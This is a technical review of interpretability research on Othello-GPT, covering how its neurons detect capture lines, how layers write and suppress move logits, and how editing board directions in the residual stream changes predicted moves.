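Each condition appears once, and the formula adds them one at a time. Lozin and colleagues call this a nested formula, and every nested formula is a threshold function. For captures of one or two discs, these weights work:

| Condition | EMPTY | Y₁ | M₂ | Y₂ | M₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron should fire when the total is at least 8. Capturing one disc gives 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, and capturing two gives 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8. The total is only 7 if the second square is YOURS but the third isn't MINE, or if the second is empty and the third is MINE. Longer lines need a wider range of weights, so a small error in the board could more easily put the total on the wrong side of the threshold. That may be a reason to split long and short lines between neurons.

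One neuron can't compute the OR over different directions from the board alone, but a layer of neurons can if each one detects a line and raises the logit of the same square. For the 60 playable squares, there are 304 combinations of square and direction with room for a capture. Each MLP layer has 2,048 neurons, so a neat solution would fit in a single layer. Othello-GPT's solution is less tidy and spreads over several layers.

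### Neuron L5N1393

The best-known neuron of this kind, L5N1393, detects the diagonal from the table above. Nanda found it in the patching experiment from *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, in which changing a game's 30th move from H0 to G0 made C0 illegal.

The layout of the board suggests why. H0 shares no row, column or diagonal with D1 or E2, so a move there flips neither disc. G0 is on the diagonal through F1, E2 and D3, so the move there probably flipped the disc on E2 from MINE to YOURS, which left D1 with no MINE disc directly behind it.

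Nanda first patched whole layers and found that patching the MLPs in layers 0, 5 and 6 had a large effect, while patching the layer-4 MLP or layer-7 attention had a small one. Patching the other layers had no effect. This is a bit odd, because some component before layer 5 had to record that E2 had been captured, and layers 1 to 3 normally do much of this recording. Several layers may record the capture, in which case patching just one of them would have little effect.

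Nanda then compared each neuron's direct attribution to C0's logit in the two games. Only about ten of the model's 16,384 neurons stood out. Nanda next patched the neurons whose activations differed most between the games. Several had a clear effect, but none matched the 75% that L5N1393 restored on its own.

In this patched run, the residual stream still represented the altered board, on which C0 was illegal. But the model gave C0 most of its original score, so the later layers can't have fully rechecked the line against the board. However, this result comes from one change to one game.

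The neuron's activity matches the pattern in its input weights. Nanda ran the model on 50 games, about 3,000 positions in total, and looked at the 30 positions where the neuron was most active. D1 was YOURS and E2 was MINE in all 30.

The neuron's output strongly raises the logit of C0, as expected, but it also slightly raises the logit of D1. That seems wrong, because D1 is already occupied whenever the pattern is present. Nanda found this hard to reconcile with the neuron having a single, clean function.

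A neuron in another model suggests an explanation. *othello gpt 0* (2025) describes a model trained on a 6-by-6 board, in which one layer-5 neuron reads F2 EMPTY, F3 YOURS and F4 MINE and raises the logit of F2. Its output also has a component along the colour directions for E3 and D4, which lie on a different line through F2. This happens because the unembedding vector for F2 overlaps with those directions, so anything that writes to one also writes to the others. If the unembedding vectors for C0 and D1 overlap in Othello-GPT, a neuron that raises C0 would also raise D1 a little. This would do little harm, since the logit of an occupied square is normally far below those of the legal moves.

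### When the pattern is there but the neuron is not active

The 30 positions where the neuron is most active show what the board looks like when the neuron fires strongly, but not whether it fires every time the board looks like that. To check this, Nanda recorded the neuron's activation on many positions and plotted two histograms, one for positions with the full pattern and one for positions without it. A neuron that detects only this pattern would have high activations in the first histogram and low activations in the second.

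Nearly all the high activations came from positions with the pattern, but many positions with the pattern had negative activations. The pattern is therefore nearly necessary for the neuron to fire strongly, but not sufficient.

The neuron's input must therefore include something that can outweigh all three conditions. This could be a further condition on the board, such as the state of another nearby square. It could also be in the 36% of the input that the board directions don't explain, which might include the stage of the game or signals from other neurons. Nanda suggested comparing the most positive and most negative examples among the positions with the pattern, but left this for others to do.

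The model can still find the move when L5N1393 fails to activate if other neurons detect the same diagonal under different circumstances. This would also explain why no single neuron was necessary in the patching experiment.

### Hundreds of pattern neurons

Lin and three co-authors, who proposed the bag of heuristics, searched the whole model for such neurons in 2024. They defined a pattern as an empty square, a run of YOURS discs of a given length and direction, and a MINE disc at the end. Each playable square has between 15 and 18 patterns. They counted a neuron as on when its activation exceeded a threshold, and compared when it was on with when the patterns were present across 60,000 boards.

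A neuron could match several patterns, provided they all made the same move legal. Without this condition, a neuron active on every board would count as a perfect detector of all the patterns combined. To get a high F1 score, a neuron had to fire whenever any of its patterns was present and stay off otherwise. The researchers found 610 neurons with an F1 score above 0.99, mostly in the second half of the network. L5N1393 might well fail this test, because it is inactive on so many boards that contain its pattern.

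The neurons in layers 4 to 6 that passed this test covered 75.2% of all 1,036 patterns. With a looser cutoff of 0.9 and no restriction to neurons for a single move, coverage rose to 90.6%.

Both figures probably understate how much of the game these neurons cover, because only 960 of the 1,036 patterns begin on a playable square. If the percentages refer to the full 1,036, the neurons cover about 81% of those 960 patterns at the strict cutoff and 98% at the looser one.

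To test whether the model uses these neurons, the researchers ablated each one in games that contained one of its patterns. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and raised that of every other move by 0.03%. These are probably percentage points, since 1.5 points divided among 59 other moves is about 0.03 each. In a position with ten legal moves, each has a probability of about 10%, so losing 1.5 points would be noticeable but far from enough to make the move look illegal.

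The drop is small, but it occurs on the right square. It is an average over single neurons, and there are 610 neurons for 60 squares, or about ten per square. Some of these neurons are in layer 7, where pattern neurons lower the logit of their move instead of raising it.

He et al. found a similar final step in the smaller model they trained without dropout. Features in its last MLP layer indicate that a particular square, such as b-3, is legal and directly raise the logit of that move. So the model can compute legality this way without dropout or many spare neurons.

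### Describing neurons with decision trees

The search for pattern neurons could only find neurons that matched a list of patterns written in advance. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* instead uses decision trees, which don't need such a list. Each tree predicts a neuron's activation through a series of yes-or-no tests on 320 facts about the board, the last move and the squares it flipped.

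The researchers trained the trees on 6,000 games. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation (R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, about 45%.

A weighted sum of the same facts, fitted with a method that keeps most weights at zero, consistently predicted the activations less well than the trees did. We'd expect this if many of these neurons detect combinations, because a weighted sum can't respond to a whole line without also responding to parts of it.

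The other 1,135 neurons in the layer are harder to interpret. Some may follow rules that require more than four successive tests, which is the limit for a tree. Others may respond to signals that the 320 facts don't include. A neuron with a low R² may therefore still be related to legal moves.

A tree that predicts a neuron's activation might still miss the part that affects the model's output. To check this, the researchers replaced the activations of well-predicted neurons in several layers at once with the trees' predictions. The model's moves remained mostly legal, and its probabilities changed little. Removing the same neurons or fixing them at their average activation sharply reduced performance, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore seem to preserve most of what later components use from these neurons.

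### Removing the neurons for one line

The researchers also converted each tree into a list of rules by following the branches that led to high activation. They could then enter a pattern such as C0 EMPTY, D1 YOURS and E2 MINE and find every neuron whose rules that pattern satisfied.

For each playable square, the researchers chose two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They picked one at random as the target and used the other as the control. Then they set all the neurons for the target pattern to zero and measured the effect on two sets of positions from 500 games, one with the target but not the control and one with the control but not the target.

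If the neurons detect one particular line, removing them should do much more harm in the first set. The results below are for the 48 squares outside the middle 4-by-4 block.

| Effect on the move | Target pattern present | Control pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in logit | 1.854 | 0.682 |
| Average drop in probability (percentage points) | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Fell below 10% of original probability | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
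| Fell below 5% of original probability | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Fell below 1% of original probability | 7.7% | 0.76% |

A move's probability fell below 1% of its original value about ten times as often when the removed neurons matched the line on the board as when they didn't. The difference was smaller over all 60 squares, at 5.8% with matching neurons and 1.5% without. The researchers suspect that different lines share more neurons for the 12 playable squares next to the centre.

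The experiments focused on probabilities because ablation rarely pushed the target move below an illegal one, so counting illegal moves would have missed most of the damage. In one example, the logit of a legal move fell from 8.56 to 4.05, while illegal moves were at about 2.19. The model had become much less likely to choose the move, but a test based only on ranking would still have counted its predictions as correct.

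The effects are specific to the line but incomplete. In about two thirds of cases, the move kept more than 10% of its original probability. In the games Nanda examined, illegal moves typically have log-probabilities about 9 below those of legal moves, so an average logit drop of 1.854 is only about a fifth of that difference.

Part of the shortfall may come from the test itself. It excluded positions with the control pattern, but apparently not those where another line through the square also made the move legal. In any such position, the model should still predict the move, so a small drop would be correct. Repeating the test only on positions where exactly one line is complete would show how much of the shortfall this explains.

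The method may also have missed some of the neurons for a line, and these could have kept the move's score up. It could miss a neuron whose activity also depends on something outside the 320 facts, as may be the case for L5N1393. Backup components that compensate for the lost neurons could also have kept the score up.

The researchers concluded that they were missing other mechanisms for predicting moves. For example, the model might use simpler cues late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal. Nanda and colleagues suggested that it might then combine EMPTY with a feature such as being surrounded by MINE discs, without checking every line. Neurons for such cues wouldn't match any of the patterns above.

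The control column shows that removing the neurons for one line also lowered the logit of moves that were legal along a different line by 0.682, over a third of the effect on the target. Some neurons must therefore help with more than one line to the same square, or affect the square in a more general way. From the board alone, a neuron can only approximate the OR of two lines, but in layer 5 or 6 it can also use the output of pattern neurons in earlier layers.

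### The legality of a move already played

At each position, the model predicts which moves are legal next for all 60 playable squares at once, and its training depends on getting these predictions right. Checking whether the move just played was legal could never have improved them, because every move in the training games was legal.

Cao and colleagues tested whether the residual stream contains this information anyway. They took 800 games and, at many points, replaced the move that had been played with an illegal one, leaving all the earlier moves unchanged. They then trained linear probes on the residual stream after layer 5, at the position of the replaced move. One probe separated legal from illegal moves, and the other also identified which of three rules an illegal move had broken:

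| Violation | What is wrong with the move |
|---|---|
| Occupied square | there is already a disc on the square |
| No capture | the square is empty, but the move captures nothing |
| Wrong player | only the opponent could have made the move |

On games held out from training, the first probe was right 89.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Given a random legal move and a random illegal one, it scores the illegal move as more likely to be illegal about 94% of the time. The second probe picked the correct class out of four 77.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

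A linear probe can find the legal moves even though a weighted sum of the states of the squares can't, because by layer 5 the residual stream also contains the outputs of thousands of non-linear neurons, which the probe can use.

The second probe did worst on moves to occupied squares, with an F1 score of 64%. A newly played square is filled whether or not the move was legal, so detecting the violation requires information about whether the square was filled before the move. The model has little use for that information afterwards. However, moves to occupied squares are the easiest illegal moves to rule out when predicting the next move, because whether a square is empty is the simplest fact about the board and is available after the first attention layer.

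The probes may be detecting captures rather than legality. Every legal move captures at least one disc, so a probe could do well by checking whether the residual stream contains any FLIPPED signal. Such a probe would easily detect illegal moves that capture nothing. Illegal moves to occupied squares could be harder to detect, because they can line up with opposing discs as legal moves do, and neurons that respond to captures might still fire. Removing the FLIPPED directions and retraining the probes would test this explanation.

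The same study's second method is consistent with this account. It needs no labelled examples of illegal moves and measures only how far the layer-5 residual stream moves from one position to the next. The researchers expected an unusually short step to indicate an illegal move, and compared the steps just before and just after each move. Their score ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time overall, with about 76% for moves that broke the capture rule and about 60% for moves to occupied squares. A move that captures nothing changes less of the board, which could explain the shorter step.

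Researchers have tested how the model computes next-move legality by editing the board directions and ablating the neurons, and its predictions changed as expected. Cao and colleagues left such a test of their violation directions to future work. The model may not use these directions, since they could be a by-product of running its usual computation on a move it never saw in training.

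## What contributes to the score of each move

A fact about the board can change a move's logit directly, because the unembedding reads the same residual stream that holds the board directions. It can also change the logit indirectly, by activating neurons whose outputs affect the logit. A fact can have a large effect by one route and almost none by the other, so researchers have to measure the two effects separately.

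### The direct path

Each possible move m has its own unembedding vector u_m. Apart from a constant, the move's logit is

logit(m) = u_m · x̂

where x̂ is the final residual stream after layer normalisation. If the stream contains a board direction p with strength c, that part adds c × (u_m · p) to the logit, before the rescaling. The dot product depends only on the trained weights. With 64 colour directions, 60 EMPTY directions (the centre squares are never empty) and 60 moves, the direct effects form a table of 7,440 numbers, which a researcher can compute without running a game.

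Only differences between logits affect the predictions, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. A board direction that raised every logit equally would therefore not change the predictions.

The largest known entries in this table link a square's EMPTY direction to the move on the same square. Nanda found them while plotting the output weights of some layer-4 neurons for *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. Each neuron seemed to record that one particular square was empty, which was odd because a single attention layer can compute that. The neurons' output weights matched the unembedding even more closely, with cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9. The neurons were probably raising the logits of particular moves, and they looked like EMPTY neurons because the EMPTY and unembedding directions overlap so strongly.

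Nanda offered two explanations for the overlap. The model may use emptiness directly. A move to a filled square is never legal, so aligning the two directions lowers the logit of every filled square without extra neurons. Or the overlap may come from the probe, which Nanda trained on the residual stream after layer 6. By then the stream contains nearly finished logits, and a square with a high logit is almost certainly empty, so a probe can predict emptiness better by also picking up the logit.

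The probe's direction can't represent only the logit, because Lin used the same EMPTY directions to follow individual squares in layer 0, where they already separated filled squares from empty ones. It could still mix the logit with whether the square is empty. Nanda and colleagues found that probes trained on different layers point in similar directions, which is some evidence for a real overlap, but they averaged this comparison over all squares and all three states. A more informative test would be to train an EMPTY probe straight after layer-0 attention and compare its directions with the unembedding.

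If the overlap is real, the broadcast that marks a square as filled also lowers the logit of a move as soon as either player has played it.

### Why colour works mostly through later neurons

Disc colours have some direct effect too. In the 6-by-6 model from *othello gpt 0*, a move's unembedding vector overlaps with EMPTY on its own square, YOURS on a neighbouring square and MINE on the square behind that. *othello gpt 1* (alfredclwong, 2025) gives the corner A1 as an example, counting columns from 1 rather than from 0 as in the rest of this section. A1's vector lines up with A1 being EMPTY, B2 being YOURS and C3 not being YOURS. These states often go together with A1 being legal but don't guarantee it.

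The direct path can supply little more than an average tendency, such as a preference for squares next to opposing discs. It is a weighted sum, so it can't check a whole line of discs, and the model needs neurons for that.

An experiment by Hazineh and colleagues suggests that the direct path is also weak. They took two boards that differed only in the latest move and edited the residual stream of one, at a single layer each time, so that the linear probe decoded the other board. Edits in the middle layers made the logits resemble those of the other board, but edits in the last two layers had no apparent effect on the next move, even though the probe was close to its peak accuracy there.

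No neurons remain after the last layer, so an edit there can affect the output only through the unembedding. Li and colleagues similarly attributed the failure of late edits in their experiments to the model having too little computation left to use the changed board representation.

This is better evidence about colour than about emptiness. Only two squares are empty on one board but not the other, and Hazineh and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between whole sets of logits, so a change in two of the 60 logits could easily go unnoticed.

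### Editing one square at a time

To measure a square's total effect on a move, a researcher can edit that square in the residual stream and let the remaining layers run. Li and colleagues did this for each square in turn and drew the results as a latent saliency map. For a move m and a square s, the map shows

saliency(s) = P(m) before the edit − P(m) after the edit

A high value means that the move becomes less likely when the model represents s differently. For the model trained on random games, the squares with high values were almost always the ones that made the move legal. For the model trained on championship games, many other squares also had high values, as we'd expect if it computes which moves are good, because that depends on more of the board.

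Hazineh and colleagues made a similar map with their linear probe. They changed the owner of each disc at one layer and recorded the change in a move's logit, not its probability. Their map can also show what would make an illegal move legal, because the flips that complete a line raise that move's logit.

A small board shows what these maps can and can't reveal. Suppose an ideal predictor splits its probability equally between the legal moves on this 4-by-4 board:

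| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | empty | YOURS | YOURS | MINE |
| **B** | empty | MINE | MINE | empty |
| **C** | empty | YOURS | MINE | empty |
| **D** | empty | empty | empty | empty |

The legal moves are A0, C0, D0 and D1, so each has a probability of 25%. A0 is legal only along its row. The next table shows what happens to A0 when we change the owner of one disc.

| Disc changed | Is A0 legal? | Legal moves | P(A0) | Saliency (points) |
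|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | no | 3 | 0% | +25 |
| A2 | yes | 4 | 25% | 0 |
| A3 | no | 3 | 0% | +25 |
| B1 | yes | 4 | 25% | 0 |
| B2 | yes | 5 | 20% | +5 |
| C1 | yes | 1 | 100% | −75 |
| C2 | yes | 5 | 20% | +5 |

The map highlights A1 and A3, the two ends of the run that makes A0 legal. It misses A2, which a move on A0 would also capture, because changing A2 to MINE would only shorten the line. Li and colleagues saw the same thing in the real model, where only the first disc showed up when a move captured several.

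C1 has the largest number, though it isn't on any line through A0. Changing it makes the other three moves illegal, so A0 gets all the probability. Li and colleagues subtracted the board's average saliency from every square, but that wouldn't remove an effect specific to C1. Recording logits avoids the problem as long as legal moves keep roughly the same logit on every board. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the training loss depends only on the differences between logits.

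Suppose that B1 is YOURS from the start. A0 is then legal along both the diagonal and the row. No single change makes it illegal, so the map would show neither line. Li and colleagues describe the map as capturing the AND within a line but missing the OR between lines. Editing two squares at a time would reveal some of these cases, although a full board has 2,016 pairs.

A saliency map combines the direct and indirect effects. To separate them, one could calculate the direct effect of each edit from the weights and subtract it from the change in the logit.

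### Which layers write the logits

Nanda used direct attribution to find which components contribute most to the logits. On a handful of moves, these were the layer-5 MLP, the layer-6 MLP and layer-7 attention, and a more systematic comparison gave the same result. For each layer, Nanda compared the average contribution to legal moves with the average contribution to illegal ones, and also compared the extremes of the two groups. Neither measure is ideal, because most illegal moves are easy to rule out, so averages are little help in judging borderline cases, and the extremes of two large groups can differ noticeably even in random data.

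Many individual neurons were easier to interpret. Nanda examined the neurons with the highest average activations in each layer and found that many wrote mainly to one logit. The highest averages were in layers 6 and 7, and a few layer-7 neurons seemed specialised for the first move of the game.

The role of layer-7 attention is less clear. When Nanda patched one head at a time in the C0 experiment, head 0 of layer 7 had the largest effect, but Nanda couldn't work out what it was doing. Results from smaller models suggest layer-7 attention may carry information about which squares are empty. When alfredclwong measured how much of each component's output lay in the space spanned by the EMPTY directions, the amount was noticeable for the layer-7 heads. He and colleagues also found many features for empty squares in the output of their model's last attention layer.

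It would be strange for the last attention layer to work out emptiness again. alfredclwong interprets these heads as writing logits, and only appearing to write EMPTY because it overlaps with the unembedding, but the post doesn't test this. The heads might also use the list of earlier moves to lower the logits of filled squares. This would be particularly useful for the final move of a game, when alfredclwong suggests a head could find all the earlier moves and leave the one remaining square.

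Some contributions to the logits may not depend on the position of the discs. The researchers who searched for pattern neurons in 2024 also found neurons that fire at certain stages of the game, whichever moves the players have made. They called these clock neurons and suggested that the neurons adjust the logits for the stage of the game, since edge and corner squares are more likely to be legal later. The researchers did not test how removing these neurons affects the logits.

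### How legal moves emerge

The logit lens shows the combined effect of these contributions. It applies the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, as though the model stopped there. Nanda and colleagues measured how often the top move was illegal:

| After layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal top moves (%) | 21.5 | 15.2 | 11.2 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

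The same unembedding applied to an untrained network gave 85.6%. The final error rate of 0.1% is ten times the rate Li and colleagues reported for this model, and Nanda and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

The rise is gradual, but later layers remove a larger share of the remaining errors. Layers 1 to 3 each remove between a quarter and a third, layer 4 removes 38%, and layers 5, 6 and 7 each remove about 70% or more. This fits the direct attribution results and the concentration of rule-based neurons in layers 5 and 6.

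Surprisingly, 78.5% of top moves are already legal after layer 0, when the model represents disc ownership only roughly. Emptiness alone can't explain this. After Black's first move, for example, 59 squares are empty but White has only three legal moves. The overlap between the unembedding and the colour directions could explain part of the rest, since it raises the scores of empty squares next to opposing discs.

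The logits of illegal moves fit this idea. In 2024, the researchers who found the pattern neurons noticed that an illegal move tends to have a higher logit if its square is next to a disc. They suspected that the model had learned a simple rule that a legal move needs an occupied neighbour, which is necessary but not sufficient for a move to be legal.

The overlap can also affect the board probes, because writing a logit disturbs the board directions. *othello gpt 0* attributes the late decline of its probes to this. It may also be why the error rate of Li and colleagues' non-linear probes rose from 1.7% before the last layer to 4.6% after it. The effect seems small for linear MINE/YOURS probes, since those of Hazineh and colleagues were still 99.5% accurate after the final layer.

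### Neurons that push legal moves down

The layer-7 MLP can appear unimportant because its neurons' effects partly cancel out. Two of the few neurons that stood out in Nanda's C0 experiment were in layer 7. In the game where C0 was legal, the first neuron's direct attribution to C0's logit was 2.43 higher than in the other game, and the second neuron's was 2.47 lower. These differences sum to −0.04, so a comparison of whole layers would miss both neurons.

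Neurons in layer 7 commonly seem to lower the logits of legal moves. The 2024 search for pattern neurons found that nearly all those in this layer strongly lower the logit of the move they detect. On average, ablating one of them raised the move's probability by about 15 percentage points, while ablating one in layers 3 to 6 lowered it by 1.5 points.

Suppose there are ten legal moves, each with a probability of 10%. Raising one of them by 15 percentage points, to 25%, requires increasing its logit by about 1.1. Lowering it by 1.5 points requires decreasing its logit by about 0.18. By this estimate, a typical layer-7 pattern neuron changes the logit about six times as much as one in the earlier layers, and in the opposite direction.

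The researchers' explanation is that the model has to give every legal move the same probability, however many lines make it legal, whereas the contributions of the earlier pattern neurons add up. If each line adds 2 to a move's logit, three moves with one, two and three complete lines would get very different probabilities:

| Complete lines | Logit before correction | Probability | Correction | Final logit | Probability |
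|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.6% | 0 | 2 | 33.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 11.7% | −2 | 2 | 33.3% |
| 3 | 6 | 86.7% | −4 | 2 | 33.3% |

A neuron could make this correction by reading the move's logit so far and subtracting any excess over 2. Its input weights would then point along the move's unembedding vector and its output weights in the opposite direction, which would be easy to check.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* likewise interprets layer 7 as doing "final output cleaning". The paper leaves this layer out when replacing whole layers with decision trees, because simple rules don't explain its neurons well.

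Language models have a similar division of labour. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes final-layer "entropy neurons" that make a model's predictions less confident. These neurons write mostly to directions that have little or no direct effect on the logits, and they shrink the logits by changing the scale of the final layer normalisation. Othello-GPT's layer-7 pattern neurons instead directly lower the score of one move.

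### Equal probabilities or protection against dropout

Nanda had suggested another reason for the suppression, based on a run in which patching L5N1393 alone made C0 look legal again. The layer-7 MLP contributed little to C0's logit in either the original or the altered game, but it made a significant difference in the patched run. In each of the two games, one layer-7 neuron strongly lowered C0's logit. Both neurons' effects became much weaker after the patch, which helps explain why L5N1393 had a larger effect than its direct attribution suggested.

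Nanda guessed that this was a response to dropout. If training randomly removes some of the signals for a move, a neuron that lowers the move's logit less when those signals are weak will keep the logit steadier. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart because the same neuron could have both effects. Suppose dropout removes one of the three lines in the table above. The logit before correction falls from 6 to 4, the correction shrinks from −4 to −2, and the final logit is still 2. So a neuron that evens out the probabilities would also protect the model against missing signals, even if dropout had nothing to do with why it formed.

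One test would be to split the ablation results by the number of complete lines. If the neurons exist to equalise probabilities, removing them should mostly raise the scores of moves with several lines. A neuron that subtracts the same amount from every legal move wouldn't equalise their probabilities, however accurately it detects legality. Another test would be to look for the same suppression in a model trained without dropout, where it should still appear if equal probabilities are the reason.

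Compensation in language models can come from neurons that are already active, not only from backups that are normally switched off. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) replaced the output of an attention head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M with the head's output on other text, then examined the 2% of cases where the MLP layer compensated most. In these cases, the neuron that compensated most had usually been lowering the correct token's score, and it lowered the score less after the replacement.

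Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, turned this into a general account. They gradually changed the signal from an important neuron or pair of neurons in four language models that were judging whether statements were true. For a later component r, they fitted

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

where E_r is the component's contribution to the answer and λ is the strength of the earlier signal. The signal is normal at λ = 1, absent at 0 and reversed at −1. A negative γ_r makes the component a counterweight, which opposes the signal in normal operation and opposes it less as the signal weakens.

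Of the 81 components the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted to the results at three signal strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between fairly well. A backup that switched on only after a failure would have produced a bend instead.

If the same account holds for Othello-GPT, the change Nanda saw in layer 7 was ordinary opposition weakening. But a strictly linear correction couldn't make the probabilities equal. If it cancelled half of every logit in the table, the three moves would have logits of 1, 2 and 3, which are closer together but in the same order. Equal logits require a correction that starts only above some threshold. Gradually turning down the pattern neurons for one move and recording layer 7's response would show whether the response is linear or has such a threshold.

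### Running layer 7 without most of the earlier output

A result from Jim Maar makes it harder to say how much the layer-5 and layer-6 MLPs matter directly. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar replaced the residual stream entering the layer-7 MLP with the sum of the stream after layer 0 and the output of layer-7 attention. The attention heads still read the normal stream from layer 6, but anything layers 1 to 6 wrote could reach the logits only through those heads.

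| | Normal model | With the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score for legal moves | 0.993 | 0.961 |
| Illegal top moves | 0.007% | 0.061% |

The direct contributions of the layer-5 and layer-6 MLPs are large in a normal run, but the model can mostly find the legal moves without them. Over 1,024 games, illegal top moves were almost nine times as common without these contributions, but still very rare.

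The layer-7 heads still depend on the results of layers 1 to 6. Maar also ablated some of the middle layers early in the game and some of the first layers late in the game, and performance did not hold up in the same way.

Layer-7 attention may make a second copy of the legal moves. Each head can attend to its own position and pass on 64 numbers, enough for one per playable square. In Hazineh and colleagues' model, about half of the layer-7 heads attended either to the last two moves or to positions an even number of moves back, which include the current position. The heads could also copy legal moves from two positions back, when the same player was about to move, although some of those moves would no longer be legal. Preventing the heads from attending to the current position would show which source they rely on.

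The layer-7 MLP could then make up for some of the missing signal by lowering the scores of legal moves less. Layer normalisation would also help, because removing most of the stream makes what remains relatively larger. Both effects could keep the legal moves ranked highest while changing their probabilities considerably. Maar's measures wouldn't detect that change if they depend only on which moves rank highest, so comparing the full probability distributions would be a stricter test.

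## Does the board state work as a separate module?

Most of the circuits described so far begin or end at a board direction. For example, Lin's just-played neurons write to EMPTY directions, and L5N1393 reads from them. Nanda called these modular circuits in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. Earlier work on transformers had mostly studied end-to-end circuits, which run from input tokens to output logits, because tokens and logits have a clear meaning and the activations in between usually don't.

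Nanda compares an end-to-end circuit to a program written as one long block of code, and modular circuits to a program split into functions. Someone who knows which squares L5N1393 reads can study it without knowing how the model worked out their states. Modular circuits should also be shorter, and researchers may be able to combine them to predict what the model does on unfamiliar inputs. But the circuits that compute the board state must write to the same directions that later circuits read. If a probe's direction is slightly off, a researcher may find neurons that write to it and wrongly assume that later neurons read it.

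### What a clean division would require

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give a precise version of the strongest claim. They cut a network into a first part, which turns the input into activations z, and a second part f₂, which turns z into the output. A simple function g, such as a linear probe, reads the board from z. The board is "causally complete" if some function φ satisfies

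f₂(z) = φ(g(z))

If the board state works as a separate module, the activations affect the output only through the board that the probe reads. A weaker version requires the board to determine only some aspect of the output. For example, the board might determine which moves Othello-GPT ranks highest but not their exact probabilities.

For Othello-GPT, the idea of a separate board module combines several claims, which can fail independently:

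| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Later layers read the board directions | editing a direction leaves the predicted moves unchanged |
| Each square is a separate feature | editing one square changes others |
| The model finishes the board before it chooses moves | the moves are right in an earlier layer than the board |
| Moves depend on nothing but the board | the same board leads to different moves |

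### Editing a square

The evidence that later layers read the board directions comes from edits. To change a square, Nanda and colleagues added the direction for its new state to the residual stream at every layer:

x′ = x + αp

where p is the direction and α sets the strength of the edit. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had used a more complicated method in 2022, adjusting the activations by gradient descent until their non-linear probe gave the desired board. Both methods faced the same kind of test on 1,000 partial games, which compares the model's top N moves with the N legal moves on the edited board. The table shows the average number of errors.

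| Edit | No edit | Non-linear method | Linear method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Each wrong move counts as two errors, so an average of 0.10 errors means about one wrong move in every 20 positions. The linear method only adds a fixed vector, yet it does at least as well as gradient descent.

The test measures only which moves rank highest. In Nanda's first experiments, a newly legal move might rise from a log-probability of −11 to −4, while ordinary legal moves were at about −2. Such a move could still rank among the top N with about a seventh of the probability of an ordinary legal move. The edits are therefore better evidence for the weaker causal claim, about which moves the model ranks highest, than for causal completeness.

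Failed edits also provide evidence that later layers read the board. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained another copy of the model on 5 million games and tried to change the owner of the disc on A1, which should not have affected the legal moves. According to the probe, the edit also changed B2. The model then gave a low probability to B4, which was legal on the intended board but illegal on the board the probe now decoded.

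### Why one layer is often not enough

Nanda's first edits changed the residual stream at only one layer. Reversing a square's colour coordinate after layer 4 worked well in the first case, but in another the edit worked only after layer 3. Changing F5 and F6 together to make G6 illegal had a weaker and more fragile effect. Later edits by Nanda and colleagues had to be made at several layers to work properly.

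Leftover information from earlier layers and repair by later ones may both contribute, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point to another cause. Cutting a transformer in two at one layer means taking the residual streams at all positions, because later attention heads will read from all of them. The usual edit changes only the latest position, so earlier positions still hold the original colour, and heads that carry colours forward can copy it back to the latest position. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that editing every position at one layer might work better, which would also be a fairer test of a module that occupies a single layer.

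Baldwin tried a much larger edit at one layer, replacing the entire residual stream at the latest position rather than adding a direction to it. Baldwin chose probe scores for every state of every square to represent the board of a different game, then used the probe's pseudo-inverse to calculate a vector that would produce those scores. This vector had no component outside the space that the board directions span.

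Over roughly 28,000 such replacements, the model gave the least probability to illegal moves when Baldwin made the change after layer 3 or 4 (4 or 5 in Baldwin's numbering, which starts at 1). When the change was made at an earlier layer, the board mostly reverted to that of the real game, and when it was made at a later layer, the vector lacked results that the model would normally have computed by then. So the board is a good place to divide the computation in the middle layers, but the boundary isn't sharp. Hazineh and colleagues likewise found that which layers use the board depends on the length of the game.

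Baldwin also edited the model's first-layer representation of whose turn it is, which the model uses to work out the board. The MINE and YOURS labels then gradually swapped over the following layers, though not perfectly. In one example, the model predicted nearly the right moves for the other player, plus two illegal ones, and errors in the rebuilt board help explain the illegal moves. If the circuits are modular, editing an input to the board circuit should change the board and, through it, the moves, as happened here.

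### Choosing the strength for each case

Lee and colleagues tested whether edits to several squares can be combined. They changed or erased discs and added the edits together at every layer. Each target board had to be possible and have different legal moves from the original. A move counted as predicted if its probability was above 1%. Over 1,000 test cases, the number of errors stayed close to zero even with several edits at once.

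However, they chose the strengths separately for each case, after trying every combination of ten values from 0.25 to 2.5. That gives ten combinations for one edited square and 1,000 for three. If only 1% of combinations worked, a search over three squares would still find about ten that did. Edits to more squares therefore had many more chances to succeed, so it is hard to tell whether editing several squares at once is as reliable as editing one.

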